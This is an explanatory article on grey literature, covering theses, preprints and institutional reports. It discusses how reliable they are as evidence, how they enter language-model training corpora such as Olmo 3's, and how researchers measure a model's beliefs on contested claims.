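# How theses, preprints and institutional reports shape what language models say about contested fields

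## What is grey literature, and what does it mean for a language model to believe something?

Grey literature is librarians' term for documents released without a commercial publisher, such as theses, working papers, government reports, and studies that charities and think tanks post on their own websites. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text that include grey literature alongside journal articles, news, fiction and forum posts. A language model starts training without the habits scholars use to decide how far to trust a master's thesis or a ministry's report. Any habits it acquires in their place come from the text and from its developer's choices.

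### Grey literature and who checks it

The most widely cited definition of grey literature comes from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg. It covers everything that government, academia, business and industry produce, in print or electronically, that commercial publishers do not control. A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing should not be the main activity of the body that produces the document. In *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, Schöpfel (2011) asked 108 information specialists, scientists and others about this definition. More than 60% found it still useful and relevant, but only 11% thought it needed no revision.

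Schöpfel complained that the older definition was too broad, since on a strict reading it makes most of the web grey literature. To fix this, Schöpfel proposed the Prague definition, which keeps the older wording and adds two main tests. Intellectual property law must protect the document, and the document must be good enough for a library or repository to want to collect and keep it.

That second test would help to separate master's and doctoral theses from undergraduate work, which suits a librarian deciding what to keep. It is less suited to studying training text, because software that gathers documents from the web can pick up a bachelor's thesis as easily as a doctoral one. The wider definition is more useful here. It includes theses at every level and preprints, although librarians have never quite agreed about preprints. "Grey" describes how a document circulates, not its quality.

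Claude Shannon's 1937 master's thesis at MIT, on the logic of relay circuits, is a famous example of a thesis. More typical examples are the half a million theses that Ingram and Fox, in *Electronic Theses and Dissertations*, describe collecting from the repositories of more than 40 American universities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is a preprint, a research paper that its authors post publicly before or without review by a journal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is an institutional report, a document published under the name of an official body, company, charity or similar organisation.

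A journal editor sends a manuscript to specialists who had no part in the work, and on their advice can refuse to publish it. Grey documents get other kinds of checking, or none:

- **Thesis.** Examiners decide whether the candidate has earned a degree at a given level. Their verdict concerns the candidate as much as the findings, and a bachelor's degree sets a lower bar than a doctorate.
- **Preprint.** The staff of a preprint server may screen for topic and basic form, but nobody has to referee the findings before the paper goes up. If a journal later accepts it, the grey version usually stays online next to the published one.
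- **Institutional report.** The issuing body arranges whatever review there is. This can be extensive: over 100 independent experts wrote the AI safety report, with an advisory panel that drew nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, and outside reviewers commented on it. It can also amount to one colleague reading a draft.

So grey literature can be checked without being peer reviewed. Schöpfel mentions surveys in France and Belgium that found some kind of quality control on up to 60% of grey items. The presence of quality control does not establish how reliable the results are.

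### How a model learns from text

A developer first collects and cleans a body of text, the corpus. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, then begins. The model receives the opening of a passage and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana" (an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model would give that token a higher probability next time. It repeats this across the whole corpus.

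Training adjusts the model to make the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) as small as possible. This expression has no term for who wrote a passage or whether anyone checked it. In the basic procedure, a token from a bachelor's thesis counts as much as one from a leading journal, and a document of 60,000 tokens supplies ten times as many predictions to train on as one of 6,000. This matters for theses, which are much longer than most articles, as Ingram and Fox point out. Developers depart from the basic procedure by filtering out some documents and repeating others.

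Later stages of training build on the first. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code from every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and question answering. A third stage used another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model, to teach it to handle long documents. The result was a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

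Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The Olmo team trained its model first on examples of good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. These steps use far less text than pretraining, but they can teach a model to hedge, decline a question or set out two sides. A chatbot's answer on a disputed topic therefore reflects its post-training as well as the text in its corpus.

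A chatbot's answer may owe little to the training corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When such a system searches the web and gives the model a thesis, the model can draw on it for the rest of the conversation. This process, called retrieval, does not change the model's parameters, so a new conversation begins without the thesis unless the system fetches it again. Two identical sentences from a chatbot can therefore have different origins, one in the training data and the other in a page the system found seconds earlier. Studying the effect of training requires turning the search off.

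### Putting a number on a model's belief

A "model belief", in the sense used from here on, is a claim that a model makes, or rates as likely, across many wordings of a question. The term implies no inner conviction. To measure one, a researcher picks a claim and a rival that cannot also be true, asks a question that either would answer, and looks up the probability that the model gives to each. The score is

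P(claim) / (P(claim) + P(rival claim)),

averaged over the different wordings. A score of 1 means that all the probability on the two answers falls on the claim, and 0.5 means an even split.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) normalise in this way in *Whose Facts Win?* to study how models choose between conflicting documents. They label the two answers A and B and compare the probabilities of the labels, so that longer answers are not penalised. They also present every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer simply because of its position.

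The averaging deals with another weakness, which is that a model's answer can depend on how a question is worded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 paraphrases covering 38 kinds of factual relation and found that every model they tried was poor at giving the same answer when a question was reworded. Models have improved enormously since, but the answer to a single phrasing is still weak evidence of what a model believes.

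In an example with invented numbers, the claim is "warning labels reduce the sharing of false stories" and the rival claim is "warning labels make no difference to sharing".

| Wording of the question (invented) | P(claim) | P(rival) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do warning labels reduce sharing?" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| "What happens to sharing when a platform adds labels?" | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
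| "Is it true that labels make no difference?" | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The average is 0.55, a slight lean towards the claim. The spread is more informative, since this imaginary model favours whichever answer the question suggests. A cruder measure counts how often the claim beats its rival. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses such a count over many pairs of test statements. On the invented figures, the claim wins two times out of three, or 0.67, which makes the lean look firmer than it is.

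Both measures ignore the probability of any reply that gives neither answer. In the second row that probability is 0.80, and much of it might belong to replies such as "studies disagree", which could well be the best reply on a disputed topic. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to conflicts between two unattributed sources, OLMo-2 7B gave it an average probability of 0.2% and Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%. A score that leaves this option out would miss the largest difference between the two models.

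Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used stricter tests in *Believe It or Not*. They planted false facts in models and measured what they call belief depth. They checked whether a planted fact turned up in loosely related tasks, whether it survived challenge, and whether the model's internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. For example, if a model trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) believes them, it should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven. The results were sometimes inconsistent. One model applied a false law of gravity when it solved physics problems but identified the same law as an error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text, so a probability score from either situation alone would have been misleading.

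### Why the word "belief" is in dispute

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) made a well-known case for doubting that language models believe things. A model may continue "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", but knowing which word is likely to come next is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. An encyclopedia also contains this fact, and nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that the argument was about when the word "believe" is appropriate and was not a metaphysical claim, and that less caution is needed as systems gain abilities such as retrieving web pages.

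At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that sophisticated chatbots have beliefs in the full sense. They reason that chatbots plainly answer questions, that answering implies knowledge, and that knowledge implies belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein take a position between these two. They think the sceptic confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product; training a model to predict text might have a similar effect. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they set four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like: it should be accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, work in the same way across subjects, and guide the output.

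Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) raise a more practical worry in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They ask whether internal states can be beliefs if they do not steadily guide behaviour from one prompt to the next. Smolin and Wilder have since tested something close to this. They gave each model 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They then inferred one number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and checked whether it could predict responses they had held back. For the most capable models, the number ranked those responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its predictions were much worse for weaker models.

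For capable models, this considerably weakens the instability objection, at least on yes-or-no questions like these, but it doesn't affect Shanahan's objection. Smolin and Wilder also found, in two models, that about half the variation in the probabilities stated for a single case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce first. Careful measurements should therefore average over repeated runs as well as over wordings.

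Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report the argument that no one has a sound way to get from the probability of a string of tokens to a degree of confidence in what the string means. That is a good reason not to read a score of 0.55 on the measure above as "55% sure". The score is still useful, because a model that favours one side of a dispute at 0.9 under every wording will keep giving its users that side, whether or not the number measures confidence.

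### False, unsettled, or a matter of values

A good score depends on the kind of claim. "Gravity weakens with the cube of distance" is false, and a well-trained model should score it near zero. Other claims are unsettled, meaning that researchers who have read the same studies still draw different conclusions. The claim that exposure to false news changes how people vote may be one example. For an unsettled claim, a score close to 0 or 1 would overstate what anyone knows. A score near 0.5 doesn't guarantee balance, because a model whose answers flip between agreement and disagreement with the wording gets the same average as one that consistently reports the disagreement among researchers.

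Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Whether platforms should remove false posts by politicians depends partly on how much a person values free expression against protection from deception, and more studies will not settle that part. Many real claims combine different kinds of dispute. "Misinformation is a serious threat to democracy" involves a factual question about how much misinformation people see and how it affects them, a definitional question about what counts as misinformation, and a judgement about how much harm is serious. That sentence can be asserted with different meanings in a thesis, a preprint and a government report, but in pretraining a model is trained on much the same string of tokens each time.

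A document in a corpus therefore has two weights. Its training weight is how strongly it influences the model, which depends on its length, the number of copies in the corpus and any multiplier the developer applies. Its evidential weight is how much researchers in the field would rely on it after considering its methods, its review and how later work assessed it. The basic training objective does not tie the first to the second, which leaves open whether they match in practice.

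## How reliable are theses, preprints and reports as evidence?

A thesis can be less polished than a journal article on the same question and still be closer to the truth. Journal review catches mistakes, but authors, referees and editors tend to prefer studies that found an effect, whereas a student has to write up the project whatever the result. Much of the evidence comparing grey literature with journal articles concerns doctoral theses in psychology, education and health, because researchers in those fields often pool many studies of the same treatment and can check whether the results in theses differ from the rest.

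### Who examines a thesis

Rules vary by country and university, but the supervisor usually marks a bachelor's thesis, often with a second marker from the same department. A master's thesis gets similar treatment, sometimes with an oral examination. A doctoral candidate normally faces a panel that includes at least one specialist who did not supervise the work and who, in many countries, must come from another university. The panel can demand corrections before it awards the degree. It rarely fails a candidate at this stage, whereas leading journals reject most of what they receive.

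The way a dissertation's research is done varies with the level of the degree. *Write-up and dissemination of undergraduate and postgraduate research* compares clinical dissertations at the University of Rwanda with journal articles. Of the 19 undergraduate dissertations, 17 studied events that had already happened. Of the 22 postgraduate ones, 21 were prospective, meaning they followed patients or collected data from the start of the project onward, which gives a researcher more control over what gets measured. Only 15 of the 22 journal articles were prospective, so the postgraduate dissertations did better on this one point. The samples are small, and the researchers could get electronic copies of only a tenth of the undergraduate work.

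*Evaluation of the reporting quality of observational studies* covers 165 master's dissertations in public health from China. Their titles, abstracts and introductions were satisfactory, but their methods and results were weaker. Fewer than half of the dissertations fully defined their outcomes, their exposures and the other factors that might explain a link between the two. A reader who judged them by their opening pages could therefore overestimate how easy it is to check their findings.

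Doctoral theses did well in the most direct comparison with published studies. McLeod and Weisz, in *Using Dissertations to Examine Potential Bias in Child and Adolescent Clinical Trials*, compared 121 dissertations on psychotherapy for young people with 134 published studies. They found few differences on individual points of method, but the dissertations had stronger methods overall. The average benefit of therapy in the dissertations was less than half that in the published studies, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for every reliable difference in method. Selective publication can explain this gap more easily than weak student research can, because only about a quarter of doctoral dissertations in psychology become journal articles within seven years, with rates from 10% to 59% across subfields.

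Selection also occurs when a thesis is turned into an article. *Gray (Literature) Matters* compares social psychology dissertations defended between 1999 and 2017 with the articles based on them. In nearly half of the studies, the authors added, dropped or altered something before publication, and a fully supported hypothesis was three times as likely to be published as an unsupported one. Pigott, Polanin and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome-Reporting Bias in Education Research*, found that authors were 30% more likely to omit an outcome from the published version if it was not statistically significant. Talbott and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with 40 special education dissertations and found a smaller bias in the same direction. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Outcome-Reporting Bias in Education Research*. In all of these comparisons,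 the thesis is a fuller record of the research than the article.

### What journals leave out

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's results to affect whether it gets published. Researchers usually measure it with the effect size d, the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). *Differences Between Published and Unpublished Effect Sizes* (Miciak, 2017) summarises the broadest comparison, which Polanin, Tanner-Smith and Hennessy made using 81 meta-analyses from education and psychology, covering more than 6,000 studies. Published studies reported effects 0.18 larger on average. Miciak points out that the average effect of reading programmes for older pupils in one recent meta-analysis was only 0.21, so a bias of 0.18 could account for most of an apparent benefit.

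This affects meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies into one estimate. Suppose five experiments have tested whether warning labels reduce the sharing of false stories, and a positive d means that they do.

| Study (all figures invented) | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article A | 400 | 0.30 |
| Journal article B | 200 | 0.45 |
| Journal article C | 200 | 0.35 |
| Doctoral thesis | 300 | 0.10 |
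| Master's thesis | 100 | −0.10 |

A simple pooled estimate weights each study by its number of participants:

pooled d = sum of (participants × d) / total participants.

The estimate from the journal articles alone is (120 + 90 + 70) / 800 = 0.35. With the theses, it is (120 + 90 + 70 + 30 − 10) / 1,200 = 0.25, so leaving them out inflates the estimate by 40%. If the labels have one true effect and each study split its participants evenly, including the theses also narrows the 95% confidence interval from 0.21–0.49 to 0.14–0.36.

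The larger pool is not necessarily better. If the master's student only asked classmates what they thought they would share, a reviewer might reasonably drop that study, which gives 310 / 1,100 = 0.28. Ideally the reviewer would decide this from the methods before looking at the result, since otherwise the review would have its own selection bias.

Real meta-analyses often show the same kind of gap, though many are too small to establish it on their own. *Can second language metaphorical competence be taught through instructional intervention?* reports an average effect of 1.05 in journal articles and 0.59 in theses, a statistically significant difference. *The effect of E-homework on K-12 students' academic achievements* reports 0.34 for journals and 0.20 for dissertations, and *What Works to Keep Students in School?* reports 0.11 for journals and −0.04 for dissertations. Neither of the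 last two gaps is significant, but one is based on eight dissertations and the other on three.

Statisticians can also estimate the bias without finding the missing studies, by looking for suspicious patterns in the published ones. Bartoš (2024) did this for more than 68,000 meta-analyses in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine*. After correction, the median effect fell from 0.37 to 0.26 in psychology, from 0.24 to 0.13 in medicine and from 0.20 to 0.07 in economics. These figures depend on the statistical model used for the correction, but like the thesis comparisons, they suggest that published studies overstate effects.

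Some researchers think that this gives theses too much credit. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* defends the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, after a meta-analysis that included student work had reached a more negative conclusion. It cites an earlier review which found that dissertations typically had too few participants to detect an effect reliably, among other flaws, and it describes the journals' preference as an intentional "quality bias". It sensibly advises assessing the quality of every study before pooling it, but the gap remained when McLeod and Weisz did assess quality. The discouraging theses also look better in hindsight than their critics expected, because replication projects across 23 laboratories in 2016 and 36 in 2021 found effects close to zero, although the theory's defenders objected to the tasks used in the 2016 project.

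### Do reviewers need to look for theses?

A systematic review is an attempt to find and assess all the studies on a question using a stated method. Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews in health care, has long told its reviewers to look beyond journals. As of 2016, its guidance recommended searching trial registries, regulators' documents and conference proceedings. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that prominent guidelines across fields recommend including grey literature as long as reviewers carefully assess its quality. Only 31% of the 1,000 meta-analyses included any unpublished studies. The share was about two thirds in psychology and in business and economics, and below a fifth in medicine and biology.

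Medical reviewers may lose little by leaving out dissertations. Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues (2017), in *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, took 129 Cochrane reviews relevant to child health and recalculated their main results without the grey studies. Only 28 reviews reported looking for dissertations, and nine included any. Removing them made a negligible or small difference in eight of those nine.

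The exception was a review of kinship care, in which relatives look after children removed from home because of maltreatment. Five of the review's ten studies were dissertations. Without them, the estimated benefit fell from 0.24 to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. The dissertations had reported the larger benefit, contrary to the usual pattern, and Hartling and colleagues warn that including dissertations may sometimes lead reviewers to overestimate a treatment's benefit.

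Eight of the reviews included unpublished studies. Removing these studies made a negligible difference to the results of four reviews and a large difference to three, though none of the three changed in statistical significance. The eighth had no studies left. By contrast, *Expediting systematic reviews* describes an earlier Cochrane review in which adding grey literature made estimates of treatment effects more cautious.

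Even if journals exaggerate effects by 0.18, removing the theses changes the pooled effect little, mainly because there are so few of them. If all studies count equally, adding grey studies lowers the pooled effect by their share of the total multiplied by the gap between published and grey effects. Dissertations made up 1.9% of the 780 studies in Hartling and colleagues' sample, so a gap of 0.18 would shift the average by about 0.003. If they made up half, it would shift by 0.09. Hartling and colleagues could also remove only the studies that reviewers had found, and they acknowledge that there may be others that were too hard to locate. Their result gives a medical reviewer in a hurry a good reason to skip the thesis databases. The reason is weaker in psychology, which supplies much of the research on misinformation, because grey studies are a normal part of the evidence there.

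### Preprints

Many preprints later appear in journals, so researchers can compare the two versions to see what changed during review. Liam Brierley and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared the abstracts of 184 biomedical preprints that had been published in a journal by the end of April 2020 with their journal versions. The conclusions changed in 17.2% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and in 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes did not alter the paper's overall message.

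That is much more reassuring about preprints that get published than about the rest. A preprint that every journal rejected has no published version to compare it with, and the worst papers are presumably over-represented in that group. The pandemic sample also favours papers that went through review quickly. A conclusion that survives review unchanged may still be wrong, because referees can miss errors too.

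Preprints can also lead reviewers to count the same results twice. Wu and colleagues note this risk for grey literature whose results later appear in a journal. Reviewers can usually avoid it by matching authors and titles, but this takes more care when the title, sample or main outcome has changed before publication.

### Institutional reports

Institutional reports vary much more in reliability than theses do. A national statistical office typically publishes its sampling methods and margins of error, and fixes release dates in advance so that a minister cannot quietly hold back an unfavorable figure. An advocacy group usually starts with a position and commissions research that bears on it. Its survey may be competent, but readers seldom learn which questions it left out or which earlier survey it did not publish. Companies have a similar interest in the results when they report on their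 own products.

A study's funder may also control whether the results are released. Researchers with US federal funding, for example, may need clearance from the funding agency before releasing trial results. Internal review does not remove this influence, because reviewers and authors often answer to the same management. Few reports get as much outside checking as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

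Some institutional documents are better evidence than journal articles. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the US drug regulator's own reviews of the trials. Effects were 11% to 69% larger in the articles than in the reviews, depending on the drug.

According to Hartling and colleagues, an early version of the Cochrane review of neuraminidase inhibitors, a class of flu drugs that includes Tamiflu, relied on a manufacturer's pooled analysis of its own trials. When critics questioned this, the reviewers sought the manufacturer's unpublished data and ended up relying on industry reports and regulatory documents instead of journal articles. The manufacturer had just as strong an interest in the reports it wrote for regulators, but these were more useful because they described the trials in far more detail, which gave the reviewers something to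 check. Hartling and colleagues advise other reviewers to ask for unpublished data whenever a manufacturer has been heavily involved in the published studies.

### AI-written theses and preprints

Since 2023 it has become harder to judge students by how well their theses are written. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) collected records of about 226,000 people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 2019 and May 2026. They ran the abstract of each dissertation through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and checked a sample of complete dissertations to confirm that the abstracts were representative. They found no AI writing before 2023. In 2026 they found it in 29% of dissertations, and fewer than 5% disclosed any use of AI.

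The same team analysed philosophy dissertations for Weinberg's *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026). Dan Sarofian-Butin of Merrimack College examined 100 doctoral dissertations in education, and the American education advocacy group 50CAN quotes the results in its newsletter *Week 324* (2026). In the Netherlands, Cursor's *RTL* (2026) describes an analysis of master's theses by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and a smaller one of bachelor's theses by *Folia*, an Amsterdam university newspaper.

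| Theses | Sample | What counts as AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US science and engineering doctorates, 2026 | Nearly all, by abstract | AI writing in the abstract | 29% |
| US philosophy doctorates, 2026 so far | About a quarter of those expected | More than 2% of the abstract | 11.1% |
| Education doctorates, 2025 | 100 | More than 10% of the text | 56% |
| Dutch master's theses, past year | Hundreds, from 12 universities | Any trace | 59% |
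| Amsterdam economics and business bachelor's theses | 50 | At least part of the text | 96% |

The rows use different thresholds and sampling methods, so they are not a fair ranking of the fields. AI wrote more than half of the text in 19% of the education dissertations and 14% of the Dutch master's theses.

All of these figures depend on detectors. eSchool News' *Study* (2025) reports that Pangram clearly outperformed the other automated detectors in a comparison led by Jenna Russell at the University of Maryland. It is also encouraging that Gross and colleagues found no AI-generated text in dissertations from before ChatGPT was in general use, although Pangram's maker gave them free credits and a discount. Other measurements appear to include false alarms. In *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025*, which covers 40 doctoral dissertations, the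 share of apparently AI-generated text is 20.4% in 2025 but 2.3% in 2020, when hardly any student could have used such a tool. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that even light AI editing of a human text makes a false alarm more likely, so some of the flagged passages will be students' own sentences with the grammar corrected by a chatbot.

AI writing does not make a finding false, since a student can run a good experiment and let a chatbot describe it. Gross and colleagues disclose that they used Claude to draft parts of their own paper, but they worry that students who skip the writing may miss failures of logic and method that researchers often discover while writing. Storey (2026), in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, wants examiners to make the oral defence a real test by asking open questions that a candidate cannot answer from a prepared text, though bachelor's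 students often have no oral defence.

Literature reviews, in which students describe what a field has found, are a particular concern. Pangram flagged almost 70% of the text in the literature review chapters that *Folia* sampled, according to Hemmer in *AI detectors flag theses as heavily AI-generated*. A chapter written by a chatbot may add little to what the chatbot's training data already contained, and many such chapters are not independent readings of the research, even if they agree.

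Preprint servers have had to deal with volume as well as quality. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the largest server in that field, stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer reviewed and accepted them. Ordinary research papers were exempt. Its moderators explained that submissions had risen across the whole site, language models had made papers without new results quick to write, and hundreds of review articles were arriving every month. Researchers have already posted preprints about a disease that does not exist, and Wu and colleagues raise the worse possibility that AI could generate fake studies in large numbers, which would weaken the case for including unpublished work at all.

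### How much does the type of document reveal?

*Assistance dogs for military veterans with PTSD* offers a rare direct test of whether a document's type predicts its quality. The reviewers scored each study against 15 criteria of sound method. Peer-reviewed studies of veterans averaged 80% (range 53% to 100%) and dissertations 71% (47% to 92%). With so much overlap and so few studies, the difference was not statistically significant. Sample size predicted rigour better, with a correlation of 0.53. McLeod and Weisz found stronger methods in dissertations, so it would be rash to assume that either type is generally more rigorous.

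A document's type is a better guide to its results, at least where authors and editors have a reason to prefer one result over another. The average gap of 0.18 comes from fields in which studies typically test whether something works. *Critical thinking disposition in Chinese students* instead pools students' average scores on a questionnaire, where a high score is no more publishable than a low one. The averages were 3.75 in dissertations, 3.88 in general journals and 3.90 in core journals. These differences were tiny, though statistically significant because the sample was huge.

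A reader can expect a somewhat smaller effect in a doctoral thesis in psychology or education than in a comparable journal article, and should look at the methods before deciding which to trust. The evidence for bachelor's and master's theses is too thin to support even that expectation. With a preprint, it helps to know whether a journal has since published it and what changed. An average for institutional reports would mean very little, because the category includes both the regulator's files used to correct the record on antidepressants and pamphlets that any advocacy group can publish online.

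## How do these documents enter training data, and how much of it are they?

Developers first have to obtain a document, and theses are usually free, while many journal articles are not. They then use software to filter the documents by features it can check quickly across billions of files, such as language, length and whether the text duplicates another, without evaluating a study's methods.

Most companies with leading models do not publish what those models were trained on. The Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3, so readers can trace how documents on a university's website end up in that model's training data.

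### A thesis and a paywalled article

A master's student might test warning labels on false stories and post a 20,000-word thesis in the university's online repository. The student and a supervisor could then turn it into an 8,000-word article for a subscription journal.

The Allen Institute's crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, started from academic sites and paper repositories. According to Ettinger and colleagues, it identified itself to each site, obeyed robots.txt (a file listing what crawlers may not take) and did not bypass paywalls. It could therefore download a whole thesis from a repository whose robots.txt allowed it, but not the full text of a paywalled journal article.

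Some of the article may still enter the training data. Publishers usually make the abstract public, and many authors post an accepted manuscript in a repository. In countries where a doctoral thesis can consist of several published articles, a thesis may also include a paywalled article. But if the data includes only a 250-word abstract, the model trains on eighty words of the thesis for every word of the article. An open-access article would have had the same chance of being included as the thesis, so the difference at this stage comes from the paywall, not the type of document.

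By December 2024 the crawler had collected 238 million different PDFs. The team then reduced them to about 108 million.

| Step | What the team removed | PDFs left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Nothing yet | 238 million |
| Conversion to text | Documents not in English, spam, and files that converted badly | 160 million |
| Near-copies | Repeats of documents at least 75% alike | 156 million |
| Privacy | Documents that expose personal information and were not meant for the public | 148 million |
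| Content checks | Remaining non-English text, and documents with more than 30% tables or 20% numbers | 108 million |

Converting PDFs to text used to be the main obstacle. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but not where one column ends and the next begins. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's solution, a model that takes an image of each page, along with any text the file contains, and writes out the words in reading order. It costs less than $190 per million pages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o costs more than $6,200. The institute's new PDF collection has 972 billion tokens, compared with about 58 billion in the set of academic papers it relied on before.

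Removing near-copies matters for theses because the same file is often in a university repository, in a national archive and on the author's own website. After this step, a thesis's weight in the training data should depend on its length rather than on how many sites host it. The student's article would probably stay in the data too if a free copy existed, since it is much shorter than the thesis and its authors would have rewritten much of the text.

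Olmo's developers filtered PDFs for personal information. A thesis could easily have failed this check, because its title page links a named person to a university, and the filter looks for such links. But the developers noticed that a conference paper and a bank statement may contain the same name and employer, though only the paper is meant for publication. They therefore had two small language models read the opening of each document, flag personal information and identify the type of document. A thesis ought to pass, although Ettinger and colleagues do not mention theses specifically. The developers describe using the document types only to protect privacy.

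The last step removed 40 million documents, more than the previous two combined. Its limits on tables and numbers are sensible for removing timetables and price lists, but they could also remove a thesis with long appendices of survey results while keeping one on the same subject that reports hardly any data.

### How much of Olmo 3 comes from PDFs?

The share of training text that comes from one kind of document depends on how many there are and how long they are:

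token share = (number of documents × average tokens per document) / total tokens.

Ettinger and colleagues drew their training text from a finished collection of 9.97 billion documents containing 9.31 trillion tokens. They list 101 million PDFs in it, slightly fewer than the 108 million left after cleaning. PDFs make up 1% of the documents but 10% of the tokens, because the average PDF has about 9,600 tokens and the average web page about 840.

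The team chose how much of each source to use by training many small trial models and comparing their test scores. This raised the PDFs from their natural proportion to 13.6% of a 5.93-trillion-token mix. Ordinary web pages make up 76.1%, computer code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04%, so the model trained on about 320 tokens from PDFs for each token from these two sites. Wikipedia's actual presence is somewhat larger, because other websites copy it and a later stage of training adds questions and answers written from its articles.

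Preprints also enter the mix separately through arXiv, which supplies 0.86% of the tokens. These papers are in their original LaTeX, a typesetting language that preserves mathematical notation. The team had 21.4 billion of these tokens and trained on 50.8 billion, so it used each preprint more than twice on average. The arXiv set ends in April 2023, but a preprint from 2024 could still enter as a PDF, and an older one might enter in both forms.

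The 13.6% is not necessarily the share of theses and journal articles, although Ettinger and colleagues label the PDFs "academic documents". The closest thing to a check is in the olmOCR paper, for which Poznanski and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 707 pages from PDFs that the institute had crawled. These PDFs were probably much the same collection before cleaning.

- **Academic:** 60%
- **Brochures:** 12%
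- **Legal documents:** 11%
- **Tables, diagrams, slides and everything else:** 17%

GPT-4o classified one page at a time, with no category for theses, journal articles or reports. A think tank's report with footnotes might count as academic, as a brochure or as "other", depending on the page. The sample included at most three pages from any PDF, so a 200-page thesis counted for no more than a three-page leaflet. Academic documents are probably longer than brochures, so their share of the tokens may well exceed 60%, but nobody has published the share for theses.

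By a rough calculation, if the crawler found all of the half a million American theses that Ingram and Fox collected, and each has 32,000 tokens (the average for graduate theses in a Turkish collection), they would contain 16 billion tokens, or 1.6% of the PDF text. If the team sampled them at the same rate as other PDFs, they would make up about 0.2% of Olmo 3's training mix, which is small but about five times the share of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The true share could be higher, because theses from other countries also count, or lower, because the crawler may have missed many of the American ones.

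PDFs fall to 5% of the text in midtraining, then rise to 34% in the third, long-document stage. Just under half of this PDF text has model-written exercises inserted into it, such as counting how often a word appears or turning a passage into a school quiz, a debate or a film scene.

The PDFs in this third stage run from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and those longer than 32,000 tokens supply three quarters of the PDF text. At roughly four tokens to three words, these longer documents contain about 25,000 to 49,000 words. Few journal articles are that long, but many master's theses and government reports are. An 80,000-word doctoral thesis is too long to qualify, so this stage may contain more text from master's theses than from doctoral ones. Nobody has counted the theses in this stage either. Its PDF text comes to 17 billion tokens for the smaller Olmo model and 34 billion for the larger,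 compared with 805 billion in the first stage.

### PDFs from the wider web

*FinePDFs* (2025) describes another large PDF collection, built by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The collection contains more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. The write-up is dated January 2025, but it discusses the Olmo 3 paper of December 2025, so January 2026 is more likely.

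The PDFs come from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers start from. PDFs make up about 0.6% of the archive, which until April 2025 truncated files larger than one megabyte. In one 2023 crawl, this left 25.6% of PDFs incomplete, compared with about 2% of web pages. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million probably truncated files again from their original addresses and recovered 137 million usable PDFs. Many of the other links were dead. Corpora built without re-downloading these files would have been especially likely to lack long illustrated documents, including theses. Older models may therefore have trained on fewer theses than models built since 2025.

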